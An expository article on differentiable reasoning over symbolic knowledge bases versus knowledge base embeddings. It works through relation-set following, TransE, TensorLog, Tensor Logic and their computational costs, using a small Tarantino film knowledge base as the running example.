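# Differentiable reasoning over symbolic knowledge bases, compared with knowledge base embeddings

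## Knowledge bases, multi-hop questions and three meanings of "faithful"

A knowledge base (KB) is a collection of facts that a computer can search. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pulp Fiction, stars, John Travolta). Volunteers edit Wikidata, which supplies structured data to Wikipedia and is among the largest open KBs. In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) put it at more than 100 million concepts. Many experiments in this field use data from Freebase, an older KB.

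A neural network can use a KB in two ways. In differentiable reasoning over a symbolic KB, it runs each step of reasoning on the stored triples, using arithmetic that still lets the network learn. In KB embedding, it learns a short list of numbers for each entity and relation in the KB and computes with those instead of the triples. The two approaches differ in how closely they keep to the contents of the KB and in what they can do when facts are missing from it.

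The things in a KB are its entities, and the named links between them are its relations. This small film KB has six entities, three relations and eight triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Quentin Tarantino | directed | Pulp Fiction |
| Quentin Tarantino | directed | Jackie Brown |
| Quentin Tarantino | wrote | Pulp Fiction |
| Quentin Tarantino | wrote | Jackie Brown |
| Pulp Fiction | stars | John Travolta |
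| Pulp Fiction | stars | Samuel L. Jackson |
| Jackie Brown | stars | Samuel L. Jackson |
| Jackie Brown | stars | Pam Grier |

A knowledge base can be drawn as a graph, with each entity as a dot and each triple as a labelled arrow from subject to object. This is why it is also commonly called a knowledge graph. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as synonyms.

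### Answering a two-hop question

No single triple answers the question "Who acted in films directed by Quentin Tarantino?", so a database needs two rounds of lookup. It first searches for triples of the form (Quentin Tarantino, directed, ?), where the question mark matches anything, and gets Pulp Fiction and Jackie Brown. It then searches for (Pulp Fiction, stars, ?) and (Jackie Brown, stars, ?) and pools the results to get John Travolta, Samuel L. Jackson and Pam Grier. Each round is a hop, a step from a set of entities to the entities linked to them by chosen relations. The sequence *directed*, *stars* is the relation path.

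None of this needs a neural network. The difficulty is turning an English question into a relation path. One option is to train a network to translate questions into database queries, but that requires training questions paired with their correct queries. Cohen, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Neural Methods for Reasoning with a Symbolic Knowledge Base* that such data is hard to obtain. Researchers have therefore tried to train on questions and answers alone.

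An answer provides less information for training than a query does. In the film KB, the path *wrote*, *stars* leads to the same three actors as *directed*, *stars*, so a system trained only on this example could just as well learn that "directed by" means *wrote*. Only a film like True Romance, which Tarantino wrote and Tony Scott directed, would expose the mistake. Some earlier systems searched for queries that produce the known answer and trained on those. Cohen and colleagues note that many queries often fit the same answer, which makes the training noisy.

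The other obstacle is the database call. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program expresses the network's error as a single number, the loss, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a KB also records producers, and the network rates *directed* at 0.49 and *produced* at 0.51 and sends the higher-rated relation to the database. Raising *directed* to 0.495 doesn't change the answer, but the whole answer changes at once when *directed* becomes the higher-rated relation. The slope of the loss is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at it, so gradient descent has no basis for raising the rating of *directed*, even though it is the right relation.

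A computation is differentiable here if gradients can pass back through it during training. Cohen and colleagues require that the gradient of any loss on a reasoning module's outputs can pass back to its inputs. Usually, the network makes this possible by passing on both relations with their weights instead of choosing one. Each answer then gets a weight that rises and falls smoothly with the relations' weights.

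Differentiability is a convenience more than a necessity. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. I-MLE, for example, runs an ordinary solver repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and estimates a learning signal from the differences between its solutions. Abductive learning reasons backwards from the observations to symbols that would agree with them, then trains the network on those symbols. Cohen and colleagues favour gradients for practical reasons. They argue that gradients are easier to implement, tune and combine with other components than reinforcement learning, which can also train a system whose symbolic part is not differentiable.

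### Stored triples or learned vectors

A system that computes on the stored triples uses vectors with one position per entity. In the film KB, the set {Pulp Fiction, Jackie Brown} becomes a k-hot vector (here k = 2) of six numbers, with a 1 in two positions and a 0 in the other four. One hop multiplies such a vector by matrices that hold the triples, an operation that Cohen and colleagues call relation-set following. A hop cannot reach an actor whom no stored triple links to the film. Sun, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries*, observe that k-hot vectors can reproduce logical reasoning exactly but offer no direct way to generalize, because each entity is only a position in an array and positions do not resemble one another.

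KB embedding represents each entity as a short vector and each relation as its own set of parameters. A formula uses these to score any triple, whether or not the KB contains it. Training tends to give similar vectors to entities with similar facts, so a true triple missing from the KB can still score well.

One of the simplest such formulas is that of TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013. TransE treats a relation as a shift through space: for a true triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector. With **h**, **r** and **t** for the vectors of subject, relation and object,

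score = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

where the bars measure length, so that the best possible score is zero. (Some versions square the length.) In two dimensions, let Pulp Fiction sit at (1, 2) and let *stars* be the shift (2, −1). The sum is (3, 1). If John Travolta sits at (3, 1.1), his triple scores −0.1, while an entity at (0, 5) scores −5.

The vectors start out random, and training moves them into place by comparing true triples with false ones. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations*, a short companion paper with the same rule, make each false triple by swapping the subject or object of a true one for a random entity. The loss for each such pair is

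max(0, γ + d(**h** + **r**, **t**) − d(**h′** + **r**, **t′**))

where d is distance, the primes mark the false triple and γ is a fixed margin. The loss vanishes once the true triple fits better than the false one by at least γ.

On a Freebase subset of 14,951 entities, with 50 numbers representing each entity, this model placed the correct entity among its top ten in 34.9% of tests, ahead of the four other models compared. Because it ranks entities by resemblance, its lists can include wrong answers that are similar to the right ones. For positions on the Costa Rica football team, it ranked forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper first, followed by the baseball positions pitcher and infielder.

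The film KB also shows a weakness in the scoring rule. If a relation links one subject to several objects, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is a single point, and all the objects have to lie close to it. *Composing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Word Embeddings* (2019) calls TransE unsuitable for such relations. In the film KB, a perfect fit to the two *directed* triples puts Pulp Fiction and Jackie Brown at the same point, and a perfect fit to the *stars* triples then puts all three actors at the same point. The false triple (Jackie Brown, stars, John Travolta) would score a perfect zero. Real training never fits perfectly, since the false triples push the vectors apart, but it has to trade one error against another. Later embeddings relax the rule in various ways.

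The 34.9% figure is a Hits@10 score. Hits@k is the percentage of test cases in which a correct answer ranks among the top k, and most results in this field take this form, usually with k equal to 1, 3 or 10. If the whole Tarantino question is one test case, a system that ranks John Travolta first scores a hit at k = 1 whether or not Pam Grier appears anywhere on its list.

### Missing facts

The film KB leaves out Uma Thurman, who is in Pulp Fiction, and Robert De Niro, who is in Jackie Brown. Real KBs have many such gaps. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites a count by Google in which 71% of the people in Freebase had no known place of birth and 75% no known nationality; as of 2016, Wikidata listed the father of only 2% of its people. Those figures are old, but coverage is still uneven. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, compared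 Wikidata's entries for oil paintings and found that 48% of the Brazilian ones were stubs, against none of the French ones. They measured how detailed each entry is, not what share of the true facts it holds.

Under the closed-world assumption, any triple missing from a KB is taken to be false, which is reasonable for a company's list of employees. Under the open-world assumption, whether it is true is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a KB that records Marie Curie as a Polish citizen and has no triple about Australia. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a system would answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. Most web-scale KBs operate under the open-world assumption.

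This splits the correct answers to a question into two kinds. Samuel L. Jackson is an *entailed* answer to the Tarantino question because it follows logically from the stored triples alone. Uma Thurman is a *plausible* answer because a system can reach it only by predicting at least one triple that the KB lacks, and predictions can be wrong, as the baseball positions were. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wang and Tong, 2024) makes a similar distinction between deductive reasoning, which applies logical rules to known facts, and inductive reasoning, which extrapolates from patterns in them.

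Researchers test plausible answers by hiding known triples from the system and counting as "hard" the answers that appear only when those triples are restored to the KB. *Efficient and Scalable Neural Symbolic Search for Knowledge Graph Complex Query Answering* (2025) defines this protocol formally. A hard answer can still depend mostly on lookup. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) reports an analysis in which 98.1% of the two-hop question-and-answer pairs in one benchmark required predicting only one link, because the other was in the training triples. *Counting Still Counts* (2025) notes that the best methods perform much worse when every link is missing.

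### Faithful to what?

Researchers use the word "faithful" for three different relationships.

A system is faithful to the KB when it returns the answers that the stored triples entail. For the Tarantino question, those are Travolta, Jackson and Grier, so a system that returns only Travolta and Jackson is not faithful. Cohen and colleagues use the word in this sense when they ask for modules that keep to the original semantics of the KB. Sun and colleagues call this being "logically faithful", and they found that query embeddings, which compute a vector or region for a whole question, often lack it.

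Rules extracted from a trained model are faithful to it if, on every possible dataset, they derive all the facts the model predicts (completeness) and no others (soundness). *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. A rule that assigns a patient every illness her symptoms indicate is unsound, because it would also derive that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model did not predict. A rule that also requires contact with someone who has the same illness derives only flu. If the rules missed the flu, they would be incomplete.

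An explanation of a single prediction is faithful when it "accurately represents the reasoning process" behind that prediction (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). Suppose a system answers "John Travolta" and adds, "because he stars in Pulp Fiction, which Tarantino directed". If the system in fact followed the relation *wrote* rather than *directed*, the explanation is true but unfaithful. One check is erasure, which means deleting the triple (Quentin Tarantino, directed, Pulp Fiction) and running the question again. Here the system would still answer Travolta, so the explanation would be in doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with "plausibility", which is how convincing an explanation is to people, a different sense of the word from the "plausible answers" above. Marra and colleagues add that an accurate trace of the symbolic step still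 does not explain how the neural part picked its symbols, in this case why "directed by" became *wrote*.

None of these properties implies another. The system that followed *wrote* returned exactly the entailed actors, so on that question it was faithful to the KB while its explanation was unfaithful. Its success on one KB also doesn't show which rules, if any, would match its output on another. A faithful rule set reproduces the model's mistakes, so if the model never returns Pam Grier, neither do the rules. Matching outputs don't prove matching reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on evaluating explanations assumes they do, and leave open whether that assumption has merit. Someone could also explain accurately that a TransE model put Travolta in Jackie Brown because the vectors were close together. That explanation would be faithful even though the answer is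 false, and it would supply no rule for the model's other predictions.

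## Following relations over stored facts

Relation-set following, the matrix form of a hop, is easiest to work through by hand on a slightly smaller film KB. Removing the triples (Quentin Tarantino, wrote, Jackie Brown) and (Jackie Brown, stars, Pam Grier) leaves six triples and five entities, and *directed* and *wrote* no longer lead to the same films.

### One hop, worked by hand

Let the five positions in every vector stand for Tarantino, Pulp Fiction, Jackie Brown, Travolta and Jackson, in that order. The set {Tarantino} is then the k-hot vector [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. Each value is a weight. Cohen and colleagues read a weight below 1 as confidence that the set contains the entity, and a weight above 1 as repeated membership. The entities with nonzero weights form the vector's support.

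Each relation r becomes a matrix **M**ᵣ with one row and one column per entity. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the KB contains the triple (i, r, j), and 0 otherwise. In the matrix for *directed*, Tarantino's row is [0, 1, 1, 0, 0] and the other rows are all zeros. In the matrix for *wrote*, his row is [0, 1, 0, 0, 0]. The matrix for *stars* has [0, 0, 0, 1, 1] in Pulp Fiction's row and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] in Jackie Brown's. (Real systems store only the non-zero entries, and a more compact scheme packs all the relations into three matrices.)

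Multiplying a vector by a matrix scales each row by the weight of its entity and adds up the rows. Multiplying [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] by the matrix for *directed* therefore returns Tarantino's row, which is the set of films he directed. To follow several relations at once, the operation first mixes their matrices. With **r**[k] for the weight of relation k,

follow(**x**, **r**) = **x** (**r**[1]**M**₁ + **r**[2]**M**₂ + … )

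Suppose a network is given the question "Who acted in Tarantino's films?" and assigns *directed* a weight of 0.7 and *wrote* 0.3. Pulp Fiction gets 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, because both relations link Tarantino to it, and Jackie Brown gets 0.7. The second hop starts from these scores and gives *stars* a weight of 1. Travolta receives 1.0 from Pulp Fiction, while Jackson receives 1.0 from Pulp Fiction and 0.7 from Jackie Brown.

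| | Tarantino | Pulp Fiction | Jackie Brown | Travolta | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After hop one | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| After hop two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Softmax of the last result | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The last row shows the output in the form that the training program compares with the known answers. A softmax raises e to the power of each weight and divides each result by their total, so that the values add up to 1. This keeps the ranking but makes the zeros positive, so Tarantino and the two films, which no path reaches at hop two, together get 27% of the total.

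Small changes in the relation weights now have small effects. Raising the weight of *directed* by 0.01 raises Travolta's weight by 0.01 and Jackson's by 0.02, since two films connect Jackson to Tarantino through that relation. These weights change smoothly, so gradient descent has a gradient to follow.

### Combining sets

Adding two vectors gives the union of their sets. The films Tarantino directed, [0, 1, 1, 0, 0], plus the films he wrote, [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], make [0, 2, 1, 0, 0]. Multiplying position by position gives the intersection, [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], which is the one film he both directed and wrote. Each further hop is another multiplication, so multiplying the intersection by the matrix for *stars* gives that film's cast. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns reverses its relation, so the swapped *stars* matrix leads from Jackson back to his two films. *Neural Query Language* (Cohen, Siegler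 and Hofer, 2019) turned these operations into a small query language called NQL, in which one line of code finds the sons of Henry VIII's daughters.

Complement is less reliable. Cohen and colleagues define it as 1 − **x**, which works for vectors of zeros and ones. Applying it to the union above gives [1, −1, 0, 1, 1]. Pulp Fiction belongs to the union, so its weight in the complement should be 0, but it is −1. The formula also relies on the closed-world assumption that any entity without a stored link is outside the set.

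### Which entities a hop reaches

For a set of entities X and a set of relations R, the R-neighbours of X are all the entities y for which the KB contains a triple (x, r, y) with x in X and r in R. These are the answers a database would return. Cohen and colleagues state in their Claim 1 that if **x** and **r** are the vectors for X and R, the support of the matrix operation's output, follow(**x**, **r**), is exactly the set of R-neighbours of X.

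The proof is short. Written out in full, the weight of entity j in the result is

**z**[j] = the sum, over all entities i and relations k, of **x**[i] · **r**[k] · **M**ₖ[i, j]

All three factors are zero or positive, so the terms cannot cancel, and the sum is positive exactly when at least one term is. A term is positive exactly when i belongs to X, k belongs to R and the KB contains the triple (i, k, j), which makes j an R-neighbour of X. The same argument applies to each further hop, so relation-set following is faithful to the KB in the sense that a chain of hops reaches exactly the entities that the corresponding chain of database lookups would find.

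The proof requires non-negative weights. If *directed* has a weight of 1 and *wrote* has a weight of −1, Pulp Fiction, which Tarantino both directed and wrote, scores zero and is missing from the films he directed. Cohen and colleagues define the weights of a set as non-negative, but their model for film questions computes relation weights as a linear projection of the question's vector, so those weights can be negative.

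A softmax over the relations would prevent that, and their model for an artificial task with longer chains of hops uses one. But a softmax never produces an exact zero, so every relation in the KB belongs to R, and Claim 1 guarantees only that *some* relation connects each answer to the starting entity. Suppose the KB also held the triple (Quentin Tarantino, wrote, True Romance), and for the question "Which films did Tarantino direct?" the network gave *directed* a weight of 0.98 and *wrote* a weight of 0.02. True Romance would then be in the support with a weight of 0.02.

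Exact answers therefore need a threshold. Applying it to the entities' final weights can fail because weak paths add up. For example, an actor reached by 60 unwanted paths, each with a weight of 0.01, scores 0.6 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Setting small relation weights to zero before the hop is safer because it removes the unwanted paths, and Claim 1 then holds for the remaining relations. Either threshold brings back the jump that blocks gradients, so it suits a finished model better than one in training.

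Even with perfect weights, NQL cannot answer some questions, such as "Who acted in a film directed by their own spouse?" Starting from all directors, two hops give everyone who acted in their films, and one hop along *married to* gives everyone married to a director. The intersection can include a man who is married to one director and acted only in films by another, because the vectors record which entities each step reached but not which director led to which actor. NQL returns weighted sets of entities and cannot build pairs, which Cohen and colleagues call its major limitation compared with ordinary query languages.

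### Weights count paths

Jackson's score of 1.7 doesn't make him a better answer than Travolta, because both answers are logically entailed. If *directed* and *stars* both have a weight of 1, Travolta scores 1 and Jackson scores 2, the number of stored paths that lead to each from Tarantino. With fractional relation weights, each path adds the product of the weights along it to the score.

This can put a wrong answer first even when the network gives the right relation more weight. Suppose the question is about films Tarantino directed, and the network again gives *directed* 0.7 and *wrote* 0.3. An actor in three films that Tarantino wrote but did not direct scores 0.9, which is higher than the 0.7 for an actor in one film that he directed but did not write.

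The softmax values also cannot serve as probabilities that an answer is correct, because every unreachable entity adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator. Jackson's weight of 1.7 gives him 0.49 in the toy KB, but it would give him about 0.0001 in the KB of 43,000 entities that Cohen and colleagues use for film questions. A single answer there would need a weight of nearly 11 to reach 0.5.

### From random walks to relation variables

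Scoring entities by following named relations through a graph predates its use in neural networks. Lao and Cohen (2010), in *Relational Retrieval Using a Combination of Path-Constrained Random Walks*, ranked journals, papers and experts for biologists this way. At each hop, their method divides an entity's weight equally among its neighbours. Along the path *directed*, *stars*, Tarantino's weight of 1 is split into 0.5 for Pulp Fiction and 0.5 for Jackie Brown. Travolta and Jackson each get half of Pulp Fiction's weight, and Jackson also gets all of Jackie Brown's, so Travolta ends with 0.25 and Jackson with 0.75. These weights are the probabilities that a random walker on that path ends at each actor.

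Lao and Cohen learned one weight for each relation path, whereas earlier methods learned one for each relation. In their example of a system that recommends citations, papers published in a given year are poor candidates, but papers cited by that year's papers are better. Both paths use the "published in" relation, so a single weight for that relation cannot separate the two cases.

*Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (Lao, Mitchell and Cohen, 2011) applied the method to about 500,000 facts that the NELL system had extracted from the web. Each path now corresponded to a logical rule, such as "an athlete plays in the league of his team". Dividing the weights helped with ambiguous names. NELL's entry for the Giants mixed up a football team and a baseball team, so the rule gave the National Football League less weight for Eli Manning of the Giants than for Hines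 Ward of the Steelers. The drawback was the number of paths, which averaged 1.9 million per prediction task with up to four relations per path. Filtering and training cut this to 271.

*TensorLog* (Cohen, 2016) moved from paths to logical rules, compiling each rule into a series of vector and matrix products. The rule that a parent's brother is an uncle becomes a multiplication by the matrix for *parent* and then by the matrix for *brother*. If several rules define *uncle*, TensorLog adds their results. It can also learn how much weight to give each fact.

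Adding path weights can give the wrong answer when the weights are meant as probabilities. Suppose each fact in the toy KB is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each of the two paths from Tarantino through *directed* and *stars* to Jackson then holds with probability 0.81, and TensorLog's sum is 1.62. The true probability that at least one path holds is 1 − 0.19², or about 0.96. The sum is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both paths hold. Computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. Cohen compared TensorLog with ProbLog2, a system that uses this exact definition of probability, on finding paths of up to ten steps in a 16-by-16 grid. ProbLog2 took 100 to 120 seconds and TensorLog took 5.2 milliseconds. As Cohen notes, this shows that the approximation is fast but not that it is useful, and ProbLog2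 also handles a much richer logic.

In *TensorLog*, Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2017) accept the counting and point out that a weight above 1 can be meaningful. For example, the weight on the fact that Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire were co-stars might be the number of films they made together. To rule out negative weights, they pass each learned number through ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. They also describe a problem with rescaling the results to add up to 1. If Harry and Fred each get 0.5 as Joe's father, the output could mean either that his father is uncertain or that the KB gives him two fathers.

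The differentiable prover in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) works backwards from a statement to the rules and facts that could prove it, as the logic language Prolog does. Prolog requires two symbols to be identical before it applies a rule, but this prover gives every entity and relation a learned vector and scores a match as e^(−distance), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a statement gets the score of its best proof. The prover therefore does not count paths, and a second proof of Jackson's answer adds nothing to its score.

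Matching by similarity makes the prover partly a KB embedding method. If the vector for *helmed* lies 0.2 from the vector for *directed*, a rule about directing also applies to a question about helming, with a score of 0.82. Entities match in the same way, so if Jackie Brown lies 0.3 from Pulp Fiction, the stored triple (Pulp Fiction, stars, John Travolta) supports the false triple (Jackie Brown, stars, John Travolta) with a score of 0.74. Claim 1 has no counterpart here, because a match never scores exactly zero. Similarity helps with missing facts, and the prover beat ComplEx, a strong embedding method, on three of four test KBs. But it has to compare a statement with every fact and rule, and Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that nobody had applied it to more than a few thousand triples.

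A TensorLog rule names its relations in advance. *Differentiable Representations For Multihop Inference Rules* (Cohen, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced relation-set following, which replaces each name with a weighted set of relations. This lets a network fill in a template such as "follow some relation, then another". With 200 relations there are 40,000 possible two-hop paths, but the template needs only 400 weights, 200 per hop. The network therefore cannot set each path's weight separately. If the first hop allows *directed* and *produced* and the second allows *stars* and *composer*, the template includes all four combinations. NQL, from the same year, made such templates easy to write. The NQL paper shows how adjusting a template's weights could produce the rule that a father is approximately a mother's husband.

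### Logic as tensor equations

*Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) states the connection between logic and matrix multiplication more generally. It observes that a rule in Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, is an einsum followed by a step function. An einsum is a compact notation for multiplying tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and adding up the results over chosen dimensions. Matrix multiplication is a simple case. Programmers have used the notation in the NumPy library since 2011, and *The Syntax and Semantics of einsum* (Wenig, Blacher and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it and proves rules for when two expressions are equivalent.

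In Datalog, the Tarantino question is the rule

Answer(y) ← Directed(Tarantino, f), Stars(f, y)

As a tensor equation it becomes

Answer[y] = H(the sum over f of Directed[Tarantino, f] · Stars[f, y])

where H turns every positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. The part inside H is the same two-hop multiplication as before. H replaces Jackson's path count of 2 with 1, which is a truth value. For the path *directed*, *stars*, with full weight on each relation, the methods compare as follows:

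| Method | How it combines paths | Travolta | Jackson | An actor with no stored path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-constrained random walk | Divides weight at each hop, then adds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| TensorLog (before rescaling), NQL, relation-set following | Adds | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Differentiable prover | Takes the best proof | 1 | 1 | Above 0 |
| Tensor Logic on stored facts | Adds, then applies H | 1 | 1 | 0 |

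*A tensorized logic programming language for large-scale data* (2019) had already used the sum inside H, defining "or" as addition and "and" as Einstein summation. Domingos proposes a programming language built from such equations, in which neural network layers and logic program rules have the same form. It also covers relations among more than two things and rules that refer to themselves. Like any threshold, H has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so a program that uses gradients has to replace it with a smoother function.

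In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) tested the exact version on biblical family trees. They started with 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people and repeatedly applied the rule that a descendant's child is also a descendant. After 74 rounds, the program had found 33,945 ancestor pairs. They then checked that another round added none and that nobody was their own ancestor. H is essential here because each round adds its results to the previous total. Without H, a pair joined by a single chain of 38 links would have a weight of about 10²¹ by the end.

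*Tensor Logic* also describes reasoning with embeddings. It gives each entity a random vector of length 1 and represents a set by the sum of its members' vectors. The dot product of that sum with an entity's vector is roughly 1 if the entity is in the set and roughly 0 if it isn't. Domingos puts the typical error at √(N/D) for a set of N entities and vectors of D numbers. For a set of 100 entities, vectors of 10,000 numbers give an error of 0.1, and a threshold of ½ separates members from non-members well. With 256 numbers the error is 0.63, and the threshold separates them poorly. Relations become smaller matrices in the same way. The k-hot vector is the special case in which every entity has its own dimension, so there is no error.

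Learned vectors are less exact, but they let conclusions about one entity carry over to similar ones, as in the differentiable prover. Domingos proposes to control this with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where T is a temperature, and argues that at T = 0 reasoning becomes purely deductive and immune to hallucination. The argument needs an extra condition. As T approaches 0, the function as written jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so it would turn even a stray similarity of 0.1 into 1. Moving the jump to ½ would fix that case, but two films with a learned similarity of 0.8 would still count as the same film. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) states that Tensor Logic with learned embeddings is exact only if the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another.

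Shah and Zadrozny's second large test was far from meeting that condition, because they learned vectors of 256 numbers for the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, and at most 256 such vectors can be mutually perpendicular. To test two-hop reasoning, they removed direct links between entities that a two-step path also connected, then multiplied the matrices for the two steps to recover the missing link. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, was 0.33 out of a possible 1. The two-step paths generally remained in the training data, so relation-set following along them would have given nearly every target a non-zero weight, though it would not always have ranked the target first.

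On stored facts, the equivalence with logic has its own limits. *Exactness at Inference* points out that it covers Datalog but not full Prolog, which can build ever larger terms out of smaller ones and would need tensors with infinitely many positions. The equivalence also requires that every variable in a rule's conclusion appear in its conditions, and that the tensors have a position for every entity in use. Size is a practical obstacle too. The full tables of an earlier rule learner grow with the cube of the number of entities, and *XLOG* (2026), a logic engine for graphics processors, replaces them with sparse bitmasks. The tensors must also grow whenever the KB gains an entity. Adding True Romance to the toy KB, for example, means a sixth position in every vector and a sixth row and column in every matrix.

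## Storage, speed and number of learned parameters

The matrix for one relation has a cell for every pair of entities, and almost all of them are zero. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a KB with 10,000 films and 100,000 people, where a matrix linking films to their writers has 1 billion cells but only a few tens of thousands of facts. Practical systems therefore use sparse matrices, which record each non-zero entry as two integers (its row and column) and one weight. The speed of a hop then depends on the order in which the program does the arithmetic.

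### Three ways to compute a hop

Naive mixing follows the formula for relation-set following as written. It sums the weighted relation matrices, then multiplies the entity vector by the sum. This takes only one multiplication, but each question has its own relation weights and so needs its own sum. Networks usually train on batches of questions processed together, and TensorFlow, the library Cohen and colleagues used, could not batch this computation for sparse matrices.

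Late mixing follows each relation separately and then weights the results:

**r**[1](**x** **M**₁) + **r**[2](**x** **M**₂) + …

The matrices are now the same for every question, so batches work. The drawback is that each hop takes one multiplication per relation.

The third method, the reified KB, has no separate matrix for each relation. It numbers the triples and stores three matrices with one row per triple. Each row of **M**_subj has a 1 in the column of the triple's subject, and **M**_rel and **M**_obj do the same for its relation and object. A hop is then

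follow(**x**, **r**) = (**x** **M**_subjᵀ ⊙ **r** **M**_relᵀ) **M**_obj

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The first product gives each triple the weight of its subject, and the second gives it the weight of its relation. For the five-entity film KB, starting from Tarantino with *directed* at 0.7 and *wrote* at 0.3, the calculation is:

| Triple | Subject's weight | Relation's weight | Product |
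|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantino, directed, Pulp Fiction | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tarantino, directed, Jackie Brown | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tarantino, wrote, Pulp Fiction | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pulp Fiction, stars, Travolta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulp Fiction, stars, Jackson | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jackie Brown, stars, Jackson | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying by **M**_obj adds up the products for each object. Pulp Fiction gets 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 and Jackie Brown gets 0.7, as before. All three methods give the same answer, so Claim 1 holds for each of them, but their costs differ. With Nₜ triples, Nₑ entities, Nᵣ relations and b questions in a batch, the costs grow as follows:

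| Method | Memory | Multiplications by a sparse matrix | Other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mixing (no batches) | Nₜ + Nₑ + Nᵣ | 1 | Nᵣ additions of sparse matrices |
| Late mixing | Nₜ + bNₑ + bNᵣ | Nᵣ | Nᵣ additions of dense matrices |
| Reified KB | bNₜ + bNₑ | 3 | 1 position-by-position product |

Cohen and colleagues timed two-hop queries on an artificial KB in which every cell of a square grid is an entity, linked to its neighbours by *north*, *south*, *east* and *west*. They used batches of 128 on one graphics processor (GPU), and added relations by inventing new names for the existing links. With four relations, late mixing was about 3 times faster than the reified KB and about 250 times faster than naive mixing. Above about 20 relations, the reified KB was fastest, and at 1,000 it was 50 times faster than late mixing and nearly 12,000 times faster than naive mixing.

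Batching accounts for part of the last figure. Naive mixing must process questions one at a time, and the reified KB and late mixing both run about 40 times slower when they do the same. If that factor also holds at 1,000 relations, the reified KB is about 300 times faster than naive mixing on single questions.

The test also gave every relation a weight close to 1, which resembles early training, before the network has learned which relations matter. A trained model that sets most relation weights to zero could skip those relations, and late mixing would then need only a few multiplications. Which method is faster also depends on how many relations the KB has. The Freebase subset that Cohen and colleagues use has 616 relations and their NELL-995, drawn from NELL's web facts, has 200, but the film KB of the MetaQA question set has only 9. Late mixing was faster on the grid with that number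 of relations.

### Memory for a batch of questions

The reified KB gains its speed by creating long vectors. For each question, a hop produces two vectors with one number per triple and one vector with one number per entity. These vectors are stored in dense form, zeros included, because TensorFlow in 2020 could multiply a sparse matrix by a dense one but not by another sparse one.

The Freebase subset has 43.7 million triples and 12.9 million entities. At 4 bytes a number, one entity vector takes 52 MB and one triple vector takes 175 MB. For a batch of 10 questions, the size Cohen and colleagues used in their training runs, the two sets of triple vectors would take 3.5 GB per hop, about twice as much as the KB. A batch of 128 would take 45 GB. Cohen and colleagues shortened the vectors by sorting entities and relations into types, and they divided the triples among three 12 GB GPUs. A hop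 is a sum over triples, so each GPU can process its own share and the program can add the results.

Running 10,000 questions took 1,820 seconds on the Freebase subset and 73 seconds on MetaQA's three-hop questions. The Freebase subset has over 200 times as many triples but took only 25 times as long, though that run used more GPUs and its questions needed at most two hops. On the same MetaQA questions, PullNet, which retrieves facts step by step with a learned search, took 1,131 seconds. GRAFT-Net took 29 seconds, but it is given at most 500 preselected triples per question.

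Sun and colleagues shorten the entity vectors with a count-min sketch. Each of several hash functions assigns every entity to one of a small number of counters and adds the entity's weight to that counter. To look up an entity, the system reads the entity's counter under each function and takes the smallest value, since other entities that share a counter can only raise it. For sets of up to 100 entities, a sketch of about 4,000 numbers has about a 98% chance of recovering all the weights. This works only if the system has already narrowed the candidates to about 1,000, which it does with learned embeddings.

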